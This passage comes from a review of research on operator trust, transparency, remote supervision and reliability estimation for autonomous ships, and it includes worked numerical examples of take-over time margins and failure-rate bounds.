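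The bottom row is also optimistic because it assumes that the operator studies the display as carefully on the more reliable ship as on the less reliable one. In the milk plant, operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. If the operator of the more reliable ship caught only a quarter of the errors, 15 wrong manoeuvres would go ahead instead of 10. Reliability could therefore reduce the value of transparency, and an experiment that varies only one of them cannot show by how much.

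None of the maritime experiments by Song, van de Merwe, Madsen, Jose or Pharmer and their colleagues varied a ship's reliability and its transparency as separate factors. Song and colleagues varied the ship's manoeuvre without showing its reasoning, while van de Merwe and colleagues varied the display but left out technical failures. The second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues came closest, since half the students saw confidence figures and the aid's accuracy differed between encounters. However, the aid was less accurate in the harder encounters, so the effect of reliability cannot be separated from that of difficulty.

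A suitable study might build on the work of Kox and colleagues, with four groups of navigators supervising a ship with higher or lower reliability and a fuller or simpler display. Unlike the students who followed the robot, the navigators could overrule the ship. They would also need to work with it long enough to learn how it behaves, since transparency may matter less once they can predict what it will do. The researchers would have to record which right and wrong manoeuvres each navigator accepted, and ask about trust in particular encounters, because a single rating at the end would mostly reflect the ship's overall performance.

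## What happens to trust when the system fails, and can transparency cause over-reliance?

If an autonomous ship gives way correctly for weeks and then holds its course towards a fishing boat until the operator takes over, the operator will probably trust it less. How much less, and for how long, depends partly on the operator's earlier experience and what they knew about the system's limits. Displaying the system's reasoning could keep trust from falling too far, but it could also lead the operator to accept the next mistake.

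### How trust and monitoring affect each other

Lee and See describe trust as part of a loop. An operator starts with an expectation, perhaps from training or the system's reputation, and compares it with how the ship performs. They revise their trust and change how closely they watch and how readily they take over, which affects what they see next.

This loop can correct a mistaken level of trust or preserve it. An operator who watches more closely after an error may see a long run of good manoeuvres and regain trust. But an operator with high trust checks less and notices fewer errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 100 encounters without causing visible harm. An operator who checks every encounter would find all 10 errors and judge the system 90 per cent reliable. One who checks every fifth encounter would find about two and, by assuming the unchecked encounters went well, might think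 it 98 per cent reliable. Distrust can also last, because an operator who always takes over never sees whether the system would have handled the encounter.

*Trust in Automation (TiA): Simulation Model, and Empirical Findings* (Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues, 2025) simulates how trust changes when people supervise autonomous ships. It uses system dynamics, a method that treats quantities such as trust as levels that rise and fall over time and influence one another through feedback loops. Simulated trust grew, deteriorated and recovered in ways consistent with earlier observations of people. These changes depended heavily on the operator's initial trust and on how well the system's performance matched expectations. An early fault reduced trust more than a later fault of the same size.

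A much simpler rule, which is only an illustration and not part of their model, shows how timing can make a difference:

trust = (3 + good manoeuvres seen) / (4 + encounters seen)

The operator begins with trust of 0.75, as if they had already seen three good manoeuvres in four encounters. The ship then makes one mistake in 20 encounters.

| | Mistake in encounter 2 | Mistake in encounter 19 |
|---|---|---|
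| Trust just before the mistake | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Trust just after it | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Trust after encounter 20, if the operator always lets the ship act | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Trust after encounter 20, if the operator takes over whenever trust is below 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The early mistake lowers trust about three times as much as a later one because the operator has little other experience to weigh against it. If the operator keeps letting the ship act, the difference disappears. If they take over whenever their trust is below 0.70, they see no more of the ship's own manoeuvres after the early mistake, and their trust never recovers.

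The result depends on the assumption that trust becomes more stable with experience. Suppose instead that trust always moved a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome, scored as 1 for a good manoeuvre and 0 for a mistake. The early mistake would then reduce trust from 0.80 to 0.64, and the late one would reduce it from almost 1 to 0.80, a slightly larger fall. Finding out which assumption fits real operators requires an experiment, because a simulation can only show what follows from each one.

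Poornikoo and colleagues tested one part of their model with 30 people who supervised autonomous ships. After the automation malfunctioned, the participants considered it significantly less reliable, trusted it significantly less and changed their monitoring strategy. The researchers regard these results as validation of the model. The results support its links between performance, trust and monitoring, but almost any theory of trust would predict that trust falls after a malfunction. The finding about early and late faults comes from the simulation, not from these participants.

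### Drivers who knew that the system could fail

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany measured trust repeatedly in two driving-simulator experiments, published in 2019. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while an automated car drove them along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For 16 of them, the system malfunctioned about halfway through, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

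Average trust in this group fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but returned to 5.7 after the next overtaking. By the end of the drive, it did not differ significantly from trust among people who had seen no malfunction. Trust also dipped when the car reached a planned limit and asked the driver to take over, even though the system was working as designed. Operators might likewise trust a ship less after it correctly asks for help, but that would not justify making it ask less often.

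The second experiment tested whether information given beforehand would reduce the loss of trust. It had 47 participants in four groups, two of which experienced a malfunction. One of these two groups knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. The other learned in detail how the safe mode worked, and that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. This group also experienced a malfunction during practice.

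| Average trust (1–7) | Little information (11 people) | Explanation and practice (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the malfunction | 5.60 | 5.75 |
| Just after it | 5.13 | 5.67 |
| At the next rating | 5.55 | 5.83 |
| At the end of the drive | 5.96 | 5.90 |

Trust dropped and recovered significantly in the group given little information, but did not change significantly in the other group. Trust before the drive was about the same with and without the warning about reflections.

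This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the researchers tested the change in each group separately rather than comparing the two changes. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two changes. The explanation and the practice were also given together, so either could have produced the effect.

Steady trust was reasonable here because the participants already knew that such a stop could happen and learned little from seeing one. But the malfunction was mild: the car announced it and stopped safely, whereas a collision-avoidance system that misses a fishing boat gives no warning. Trust ratings also don't show whether the informed participants would have noticed a failure that the car did not announce.

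### Does fuller reasoning make people accept wrong advice?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a 2021 experiment by Adella Bhaskara and others, in which people managed several uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the advice. They rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from correct advice.

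Later experiments with similar tasks gave a more favourable result. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools six of the group's experiments with uncrewed vehicles. When shown fuller reasoning, the students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, had better sensitivity (*d′*), and reported less workload and more trust. However, they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and their bias (*c*) shifted towards agreement. Bhaskara's experiment does not seem to be among the six, since all four of the earlier experiments in the analysis found better sensitivity.

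Bias can shift even when people accept no more wrong advice than before. If acceptance of right advice rises from 86 to 91 per cent, as in the 2024 experiment on confidence labels, and acceptance of wrong advice stays at 27 per cent, *c* moves from −0.23 to −0.36, because any rise in acceptance lowers *c*, which indicates a greater tendency to agree. The pooled result therefore shows that transparency failed to protect people from wrong advice, but it does not show that transparency made them accept more of it.

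*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) varied reliability and transparency separately, which none of the maritime experiments did. Each of the 193 participants used an automated adviser that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Every display showed some of the adviser's reasoning, but half the participants also saw how it had calculated its scores. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the adviser's information was accurate.

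People tended to reject too much good advice from the less reliable adviser, and the fuller display eliminated this problem. They also tended to accept too much bad advice from the more reliable adviser, but there the fuller display did not help. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an adviser less once it has a good record. This is a serious concern for ships, because an owner would probably want a collision-avoidance system to be right far more than 90 per cent of the time, and transparency may do least to help people catch errors in systems that reliable.

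Explaining an aid's advice can also raise trust without changing which advice people accept. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked people to find which of six ships on a screen was following or approaching their own. An aid that was right 87 per cent of the time highlighted the likeliest ship, and half the participants also saw why it had chosen that ship. Among the 126 people analysed, those who saw the reason rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the others. But the study found no effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, which was high, at 71 per cent overall.

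Transparency might still be worth having even if it did increase acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose a system proposes the right manoeuvre in 95 of 100 encounters, and a fuller display raises acceptance of right manoeuvres from 90 to 95 per cent and of wrong ones from 30 to 40 per cent. Over those 100 encounters, operators would reject 4.75 fewer right manoeuvres and accept 0.5 more wrong ones. The display would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong manoeuvre were more than 9.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The ratio could easily be higher than that in open water, where a needless override may waste only a little time, but it may be lower in dense traffic, where a hesitant override can itself cause danger.

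### When a reason helped and a further detail did not

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency, which they measured mainly by how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, one of them crewed, through a simulated environment. When the convoy approached a possible threat or obstacle, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a different route, but it was right only 66 per cent of the time. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation, so they could not give each suggestion their full attention.

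One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog on the planned route. A third saw the reason and when RoboLeader had received the information, which could indicate that it was out of date.

In the first experiment, the 60 participants knew about possible events on their planned route but had no information about the alternative. Giving the reason reduced complacency without increasing workload or slowing decisions. When the display added the time of the report, complacency returned, performance fell and trust became less calibrated. In the second experiment, participants could see possible events on both routes. The reason alone made little difference, but adding the time again seemed to encourage complacency, with worse performance and quicker decisions.

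Wright and colleagues attribute the harm to ambiguity. The time of a report is relevant, but someone who doesn't know how quickly fog clears can't tell whether an old report is still accurate, and may leave the decision to the agent. A ship's display could cause the same problem by stating that the last AIS message from another vessel arrived three minutes ago. The operator would also need to know how far the vessel could have moved since then and whether the planned turn would still be safe. The experiments tested only one such detail, so they don't show that every detail beyond a reason is harmful.

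Wright's results show that reasons can reduce over-reliance. This seems to conflict with Bhaskara's result, but the comparisons differed. Wright's second group received a reason and the first did not, and participants in the first experiment had little other information. In the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, even the simpler displays gave people all the facts they needed to work out the answer.

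### How a reason can take the place of a check

Psychologists call it automation bias when people treat a system's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Plausible reasons could encourage this bias by making the output look as though someone had already checked it. In the crossing encounter, every stated reason for the starboard turn may be true even if the system has failed to detect a fishing boat. Agreeing with those reasons would not reveal the error, because the boat would be missing from them as well as from the plan.

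The experiments with uncrewed vehicles included a similar error. The adviser sometimes left a relevant factor, such as rain, out of its calculation. The map still showed the factor, and the fuller display showed which factors the adviser had counted, so a student could find the error by comparing the two. This is like comparing the camera picture with the objects that a ship's system has marked on the radar display. Even so, the pooled results show no overall improvement in rejecting wrong advice with the fuller display.

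The students may have read the reasoning to confirm the advice, without looking for what was missing. Theories of monitoring predict this if people expect further checking to be little use. The students may instead have tried to check and failed, because a missing symbol is harder to notice than a wrong one. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention unpublished data in which people with better control of their attention gained more from the fuller display, which suggests that the amount of information was part of the problem. They recommend eye tracking to find out how people use the information.

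In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. People were more accurate when the system explained its reasoning more fully, but this did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. An operator with little time may be able to read the system's reason or look at the camera, but not both.

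### What might keep operators checking

As a remedy, Jose and colleagues suggested letting people who supervise ships ask for reasoning when they need it. People might be more likely to study information they have asked for. In a 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time. The students asked for the fuller display on only about 41 per cent of missions, and roughly a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they had rated as difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate when they chose the display than when the experimenters chose it, and in the first experiment having the choice also increased their workload.

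This remedy also has a weakness when the system misses a vessel. An operator will probably ask for more information when an encounter looks difficult, but the crossing may look simple because the fishing boat is not on the display.

Reminders to be careful have not helped either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants were told, whenever their trust was inappropriate, to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback was too general to tell them where to look, and they used the advice no more accurately than people who didn't receive it.

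Experiments that made errors more consequential have produced mixed results. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that people checked advice more and rejected more of the wrong advice when an error would have worse consequences. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method in the first of their 2025 experiments, reducing students' bonuses more for errors on high-risk missions, but found no such benefit. People responsible for a ship have much more at stake than part of a bonus, which limits what either result can show about them.

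Giving people more independent information may be more promising. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) compared the two convoy experiments and found that participants who had information about both routes trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its suggestions, whatever reasoning they saw. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, and the comparison is between separate experiments. But the result supports keeping the camera and raw radar pictures in view beside the explanation, so that an operator could find a vessel the system has missed.

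Training could then give operators a reason to use those sources. The Ulm experiment supports explaining a system's limits and letting people experience a failure before they rely on it, although it measured trust, not error detection. Practice should also include failures without a warning, because an operator who has trained only on failures with warnings may come to assume that all is well whenever there is no warning. In one exercise, the display might show a turn that looks correct and give a sound reason for it, while a small boat appears only on camera. The instructor could record whether the trainee finds the boat before accepting the turn, and repeat the test months later, after the trainee has seen a long run of good manoeuvres.

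## What changes when the operator is ashore and watches several ships?

An officer on a ship's bridge might also spot that small boat by looking out of the window. An operator ashore sees the scene only through sensors, a data link and a screen, and may have other ships to watch. Most of the experiments on trust and transparency had one person watch one ship for a short session, so they don't show how distance, long watches and divided attention affect an operator's ability to check the system.

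### What the operator can no longer check directly

Remote operators lack the physical cues they would have aboard, as Lynch points out, so they depend more on technology. An officer aboard feels the ship heel as it starts to turn and hears the engine slow down. These cues don't pass through the collision-avoidance system, so they are an independent check on it. Ashore, most of the evidence comes through the same sensors and software that the operator is supposed to check.

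Ordinary ship's instruments don't make up for this loss. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight empirical studies, including one from 2018 in which participants monitored six cargo ships from shore with standard charts, radar and video. The review reports that these tools, which had not been adapted for use ashore, reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and increased automation bias. Participants also had difficulty verifying the information.

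Data can arrive late too. If a chart updates every four seconds, the two ships in the crossing encounter come about 35 metres closer between updates, which hardly matters in open water. A ferry approaching a quay at 3 knots moves about 6 metres in that time, which might matter. It is worse if the picture freezes without any sign that it has, because the operator can mistake an old image of an empty sea for a live one. If the link fails completely, the operator can't intervene at all, so they have to decide beforehand whether they trust the ship to cope alone in an area with poor coverage.

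Faulty data are hard to spot even from the bridge. Saghafian and colleagues' review includes a survey of 69 Swedish pilots who used a portable tool that predicts a ship's course. The pilots valued the tool, but often had no formal training in using it and struggled to detect sensor errors. An operator ashore would have the same difficulty and would also lack the view from the window.

Someone may also tamper with the data. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones (2025), in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, interviewed 76 people connected with autonomous shipping. They warn that a cyber incident reduces a remote operator's awareness further because there may be no crew aboard to witness it or respond. They also cite a European project, MOSES, in which analysts attributed 43 per cent of the causal factors they identified in loss scenarios to cyberattacks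 or connectivity problems. This figure is not a share of actual accidents.

In the crossing encounter, false satellite signals might make the uncrewed ship appear 1 nautical mile east of its true position. If the software calculated the CPA from that position and the other ship's AIS broadcast, the display would show a passing distance of 0.99 miles instead of 0.28. Any explanation based on that figure would repeat the error. But radar measures the distance between the ships directly, so the other ship's radar echo and its AIS symbol would appear a mile apart on the chart. An operator could notice this if the display kept the two separate, but not if the software merged them into one symbol.

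After such an attack, the operator should trust the ship's reported position less, but has no new reason to doubt how the ship applies the COLREGs. People may struggle to make this distinction, as the students in the milk plant experiment did with the pump and its display.

### Does a more immersive view help?

Designers have tried to restore some of the missing cues with wider views and sound. *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust* (Gregor, Allison and Heffner, 2023) compared three ways of watching a simulated container ship sail itself through Arctic ice, accompanied by three small uncrewed vessels and a drone. Each participant used a television, a concave projection screen and a virtual-reality headset for about eight minutes each. Of the 39 participants, 28 were undergraduates and only two had any experience with boats. Gregor's thesis of the same title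 (2023) gives the full results.

Every two minutes, a recorded call prompted the participant to answer a question about the scene while the simulation continued. The participant then rated their trust in the ship's ability to navigate safely, from 1 to 7, and their motion sickness.

Neither trust nor accuracy differed significantly across the three displays. Trust tended to be highest with the television, and accuracy with the projection screen. A few differences between pairs of displays were significant, but Gregor tested them on six overlapping versions of the data, so some may be due to chance. Accuracy was also a coarse measure, since each person answered only three questions per display. The clearest result was that people wearing the headset took more than twice as long to accept a question. The pointer could be far from the button in the headset's all-round view, and the controller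 was less familiar than a mouse. Motion sickness also tended to increase with immersion.

Gregor favours the projection screen, partly because it produced trust ratings closer to the middle of the scale. The thesis treats moderate trust as calibrated because the ship might have hit ice. However, the experiment did not establish how much trust the ship deserved. If the ship avoided the ice every time, the higher ratings with the television may have been better calibrated.

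With the projection screen and the headset, people who gave more correct answers per second tended to trust the ship more. Gregor had expected the opposite. Perhaps people trust a ship more when they can follow what it is doing, or perhaps people who were comfortable with the equipment scored higher on both measures.

The Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has built a more elaborate workstation called Prometheus. Early prototypes included a single screen in a van, and after seven design cycles the workstation had a 225-degree display, spatial sound and vibration feedback. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that tests with the small ferry *milliAmpere1* found substantially better situation awareness and lower cognitive load. It does not give the number of participants or the size of either effect, and it does not separate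 the effect of the wide display from that of the sound or vibration.

*Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (2024) describes NTNU's three-week public trial of *milliAmpere2* in autumn 2022. The ferry made almost 500 trips over a 100-metre crossing and carried more than 1,500 passengers. The researchers collected passengers' and safety operators' views on trust and safety. *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* reports that the trial revealed the need for an interface that displays information about the system. It also reports that operators have since run a commercial ferry, *MF Estelle*, from 600 kilometres away. Both operations demonstrate that the technology works on short routes, but neither compared displays, so they can't show which one helps an operator judge when to step in.

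### Quiet watches and sudden hand-overs

The better the ship performs, the less the operator has to do. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators on long ocean passages to intervene so seldom that they lose their skills and their "ship sense". Their trust is then harder to calibrate, because they see few failures from which to learn the system's limits and become less able to recognise a failure when one occurs.

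Zhang and colleagues distinguish two supervisory roles. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stands by until the system requests help. The passive role is only safe if the system detects its own problems, because it won't request help with a fishing boat it has missed.

NTNU researchers tested both kinds of intervention. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 gamers and navigators respond to simulated critical events. In the hand-over, the automation detected the event and gave up control. In the take-over, the participant had to detect it. The experiment varied five conditions:

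| Condition | Versions compared | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ships supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse with 3 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |
| Quiet monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, though it affected boredom |
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group excelled |

Five conditions with two versions each make 32 combinations, so there was probably one participant per combination and each comparison was between two groups of 16. Groups that small can reliably show only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the lack of a clear difference between gamers and navigators is weak evidence that seafaring experience doesn't matter. Thirty minutes is also far shorter than a real watch, and longer quiet periods might do more harm.

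An operator's employer can also affect the decision to intervene. In Aarset (2026), *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, the NTNU researchers Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos ask whether penalising operators for taking control could influence safety decisions. If it did, an operator might not take control even if they didn't trust the ship.

### A time budget for taking over

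Some evidence on how long a hand-over takes comes from crewed ships. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In their most stressful calls, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

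These times were recalled rather than measured, and they include the walk to the bridge. A remote operator may already be at the console but has no officer beside them to explain the problem, which could be a serious disadvantage. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters considered the officer's hand-over effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages.

The time left over in a take-over is

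margin = time to CPA − link delay − reading time − decision time − ship's response time

Suppose an uncrewed ship making 12 knots detects a stopped fishing boat 1 nautical mile directly ahead, which it will reach in 300 seconds. The system asks the operator to take over, and the operator wants to turn 40 degrees and pass a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres) from the boat. If the ship continues straight for 60 seconds before it responds to the helm, it needs another 117 seconds on the new course to move that far sideways, for a total response time of 177 seconds. In the table, a fuller explanation takes 30 seconds to read, and an operator who is busy with another ship needs 60 seconds to leave that ship safely.

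| Seconds | Short display | Fuller explanation | Short display, operator busy | Fuller explanation, operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to CPA | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Leaving the other ship | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Link delay, both ways | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading the display | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Deciding | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ship's response | 177 | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| **Margin** | **28** | **−2** | **−32** | **−62** |
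| Passing distance (metres) | 575 | 455 | 335 | 215 |

Reading the fuller explanation takes up the whole margin. This matters little to an operator with one ship, who still passes at almost the intended distance, but more to an operator who was already late, because each second of delay reduces the passing distance by about 4 metres. The navigators who took longer to comprehend displays with reasoning would lose distance this way in every urgent hand-over.

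An explanation can also save time. If it showed the operator where the boat was and shortened the decision by more than 30 seconds, it would increase the margin. A hand-over message should therefore begin with the location of the danger and the time left, and give the system's reasons later.

*MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) uses two quantities to plan for such cases. The maximum response time runs from the system's request until the operator can respond appropriately. The response deadline is the shortest time from detecting a possible problem until the ship must start a fall-back procedure to reach a safe state. In the example, the deadline is 123 seconds. With the short display, an operator who isn't busy has a maximum response time of 95 seconds and can act before the deadline. With the fuller explanation, the response time rises to 125 seconds, so the ship should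 begin its own emergency manoeuvre before the operator is ready. The operator needs to know what that manoeuvre will be, or the operator and the ship might give conflicting orders.

Braga and Fjørtoft give a response time under 20 seconds and a deadline under 30 seconds as example limits for normal operation. Those limits would suit an operator who was already following the ship, but probably not one whose attention was elsewhere.

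### How many ships can one operator watch?

The European project MUNIN suggested a maximum of six ships per operator (cited in Braga and Fjørtoft), but later evidence gives reasons for caution. In an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, operators already performed worse with three ships than with one. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that the right ratio still needs research.

In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of divided attention. Students worked with two kinds of automated agent. One recommended which uncrewed vehicle to send on a task, and the other kept a vessel on a set path while the student watched four readings for signs of trouble. In the first experiment, 12 students worked with either one agent at a time or two at once, with the same total amount of work. In the second, 22 students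 used either a simpler display or one that also showed the agents' reasoning.

| Average score | One agent at a time | Two at once | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 25.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Difficulty following the agents | 12.7 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct decisions | not analysed | not analysed | 74.5% | 82% |

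Watching two agents at once made the work harder, even though the amount of work was the same. Students who watched two agents of different kinds rated their awareness lower (15.1) than those who watched two of the same kind (18.2). An operator might therefore find three identical ferries easier to supervise than a ferry, a tanker and a survey vessel.

The fuller display improved every measure, a better result than in many experiments on transparency. This may be partly because the display did some of the students' work by showing calculations and diagnosing abnormal readings. Xu and colleagues did not measure trust, and the students rated their own awareness. The second experiment also did not vary the number of agents, so it cannot show whether transparency becomes more or less useful as an operator supervises more ships.

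No single ceiling is likely to suit every fleet, because the risk depends on how often ships need attention at the same moment. If each ship needs the operator's full attention for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others, then when one ship calls for help

chance that another of the *n* ships already needs attention = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Share of time each ship needs full attention | 2 ships | 3 ships | 6 ships |
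|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (open ocean) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% (busy coast) | 20% | 36% | 67% |

The shares are invented, but they show why six ships might be manageable in mid-ocean and far too many near a port. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because ships in the same fog would need help at the same time, as would ships that had received the same faulty software update.

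Watching several ships also complicates trust calibration, because the operator must decide whether one ship's mistake should lower trust in the others. If a software fault made the ship misjudge a crossing, the operator should have less trust in every ship that runs the same software, but if the cause was salt on a camera lens, only in that ship. An operator who sees only the bad manoeuvre can't tell which response is right, so the display should show whether the fault was in a sensor or in the planning software.

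### Displays that change with need

An operator supervising six ships has no time to read six full explanations. Too much information can do harm even when it is relevant. Gregor cites simulations of military command in which excess information could reduce both situation awareness and trust. Many researchers therefore want adaptive transparency, which means showing the operator more or less information as needed.

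Saghafian and colleagues call for guidelines on it, mainly because Madsen and colleagues found that too much transparency could make people passive. But none of the eight studies, as the review describes them, compared an adaptive display with a fixed one.

Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive display that would adjust its explanations to the operator's mental state. They discuss measuring that state with methods such as electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. They expect the display to reduce cognitive load and make take-overs more timely. They based the proposal on earlier research and have not tested it on operators.

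Letting people ask for reasoning did not make decisions more accurate in the student experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. An operator watching several ships would also have to suspect a problem on the right ship before asking.

Software could instead add explanations when traffic becomes complex. This would spare operators the extra workload that officers reported when they were given contrastive explanations in simple encounters. However, the software would judge complexity from the traffic it had detected, so it might keep the display brief just when it had missed a vessel. It would be safer to also add explanations in conditions such as sun glare, fog or a disagreement between radar and AIS.

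Software that simplifies the display when it classifies the operator as overloaded may do so mostly at the wrong times if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5 per cent of the time, and the software detects 80 per cent of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. It would correctly simplify the display 4 per cent of the time and wrongly simplify it 9.5 per cent of the time. About seven in ten of the simplified displays would appear when the operator was coping well and might have wanted the detail.

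A display that changes by itself can also be less predictable. If a warning about sensor quality is missing, the operator has to work out whether the sensors are fine or the software has hidden the warning to reduce their workload. An operator who can't tell may misjudge the ship. Designers could reduce this risk by always keeping the planned track, the detected objects and the camera picture in the same place. Only the additional reasoning would vary, and the display would show when something was hidden and let the operator bring it back.

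The prototype in *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) divides information among several screens. One gives an overview of the fleet and shows which ferry needs attention first. A second shows the details of a selected event, including the system's recommendation, and lets the operator respond. Smaller screens show the state of individual ferries. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its overall logic understandable, but no operator has yet used it to supervise a fleet.

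## How can the reliability that trust should match be established?

An operator's trust can match a ship's reliability only if somebody knows how reliable the ship is. In the experiments, researchers set the error rate and could compare trust with it. Nobody sets the rate at sea, and a ship safe enough for service will rarely make a serious mistake while any one operator is watching. Officers ask for reliable automation, but they see too few serious mistakes from the console to measure its reliability.

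### What a clean record shows

Suppose a ship has the same probability *p* of failing in every encounter. The chance that it completes *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to an invented ship that has to manoeuvre for other traffic twice a day, 300 days a year.

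| Encounters without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 5 weeks |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 1 year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but an operator has little means of finding out. A ship that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 55 per cent chance of a year without a failure, and a ship that fails once in 10,000 has a 94 per cent chance. Two operators could therefore both see no failures in a year, even if one ship's failure rate is ten times the other's.

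The formula also overstates what operators can learn, because it assumes that every encounter is an equally good test. If only 60 of the 600 encounters in a year were among fishing boats, a clean record would put an upper limit of about 1 in 20 on the failure rate there, compared with 1 in 200 for all encounters. Operators would learn even less from 600 meetings with the same ferry on the same route.

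Operators must also recognise every failure. If the system fails to detect a fishing boat and passes 200 metres from it by luck, the operator may count this as a success. The record also leaves out encounters in which the operator took over, which were probably the hard ones. Finally, the system must stay the same. After a software update, the old record is evidence about the new version only if someone can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

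A fleet gathers evidence faster. Fifty ships with the same software in similar waters would have 30,000 encounters in a year. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The operator would have to learn the failure rate from the company's records, since no one person could have watched all those encounters.

### Searching for failures in simulation

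Engineers try to find failures before a ship enters service, mostly in simulation. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe how this works and what it demands of the people who run the tests. All four work for DNV, a classification society that approves such systems. Their example is a prototype from 2020 that tests a navigation system in a loop:

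1. A scenario manager sets the weather and the positions, courses and speeds of the other vessels.
2. The navigation system steers its ship through the simulated encounter.
3. An automatic evaluator scores the result against criteria such as the COLREGs. Software testers call whoever or whatever judges a test the "test oracle".
4. A search program uses the scores to create new scenarios in areas where the system did badly.

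The search is necessary because nobody can test every combination. If a scenario had ten features with ten possible values each, there would be 10 billion scenarios, and testing them at one per second would take more than 300 years. Vasanthan and colleagues picture the scenarios as a distribution with a long tail. Testing must find the failures that a ship would meet within months. Situations that might occur once in 100 years lie further along the tail, and at some point the testers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

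A search that looks for failures will find more of them than a ship would meet at sea, so the share of failed tests is not the ship's failure rate. To estimate that rate, engineers have to weight each kind of encounter by how often it occurs:

failure rate at sea = Σ (share of encounters of each kind × failure rate in that kind)

| Invented example | Share of encounters at sea | Failure rate in simulation | Contribution to overall rate |
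|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Fishing boats, clear weather | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fishing boats, fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.38% |

If the testers ran equal numbers of each kind of encounter, the ship would fail about 7 per cent of the tests but only 0.38 per cent of encounters at sea. The operator most needs the separate rates, because fishing boats in fog account for over half of the failures.

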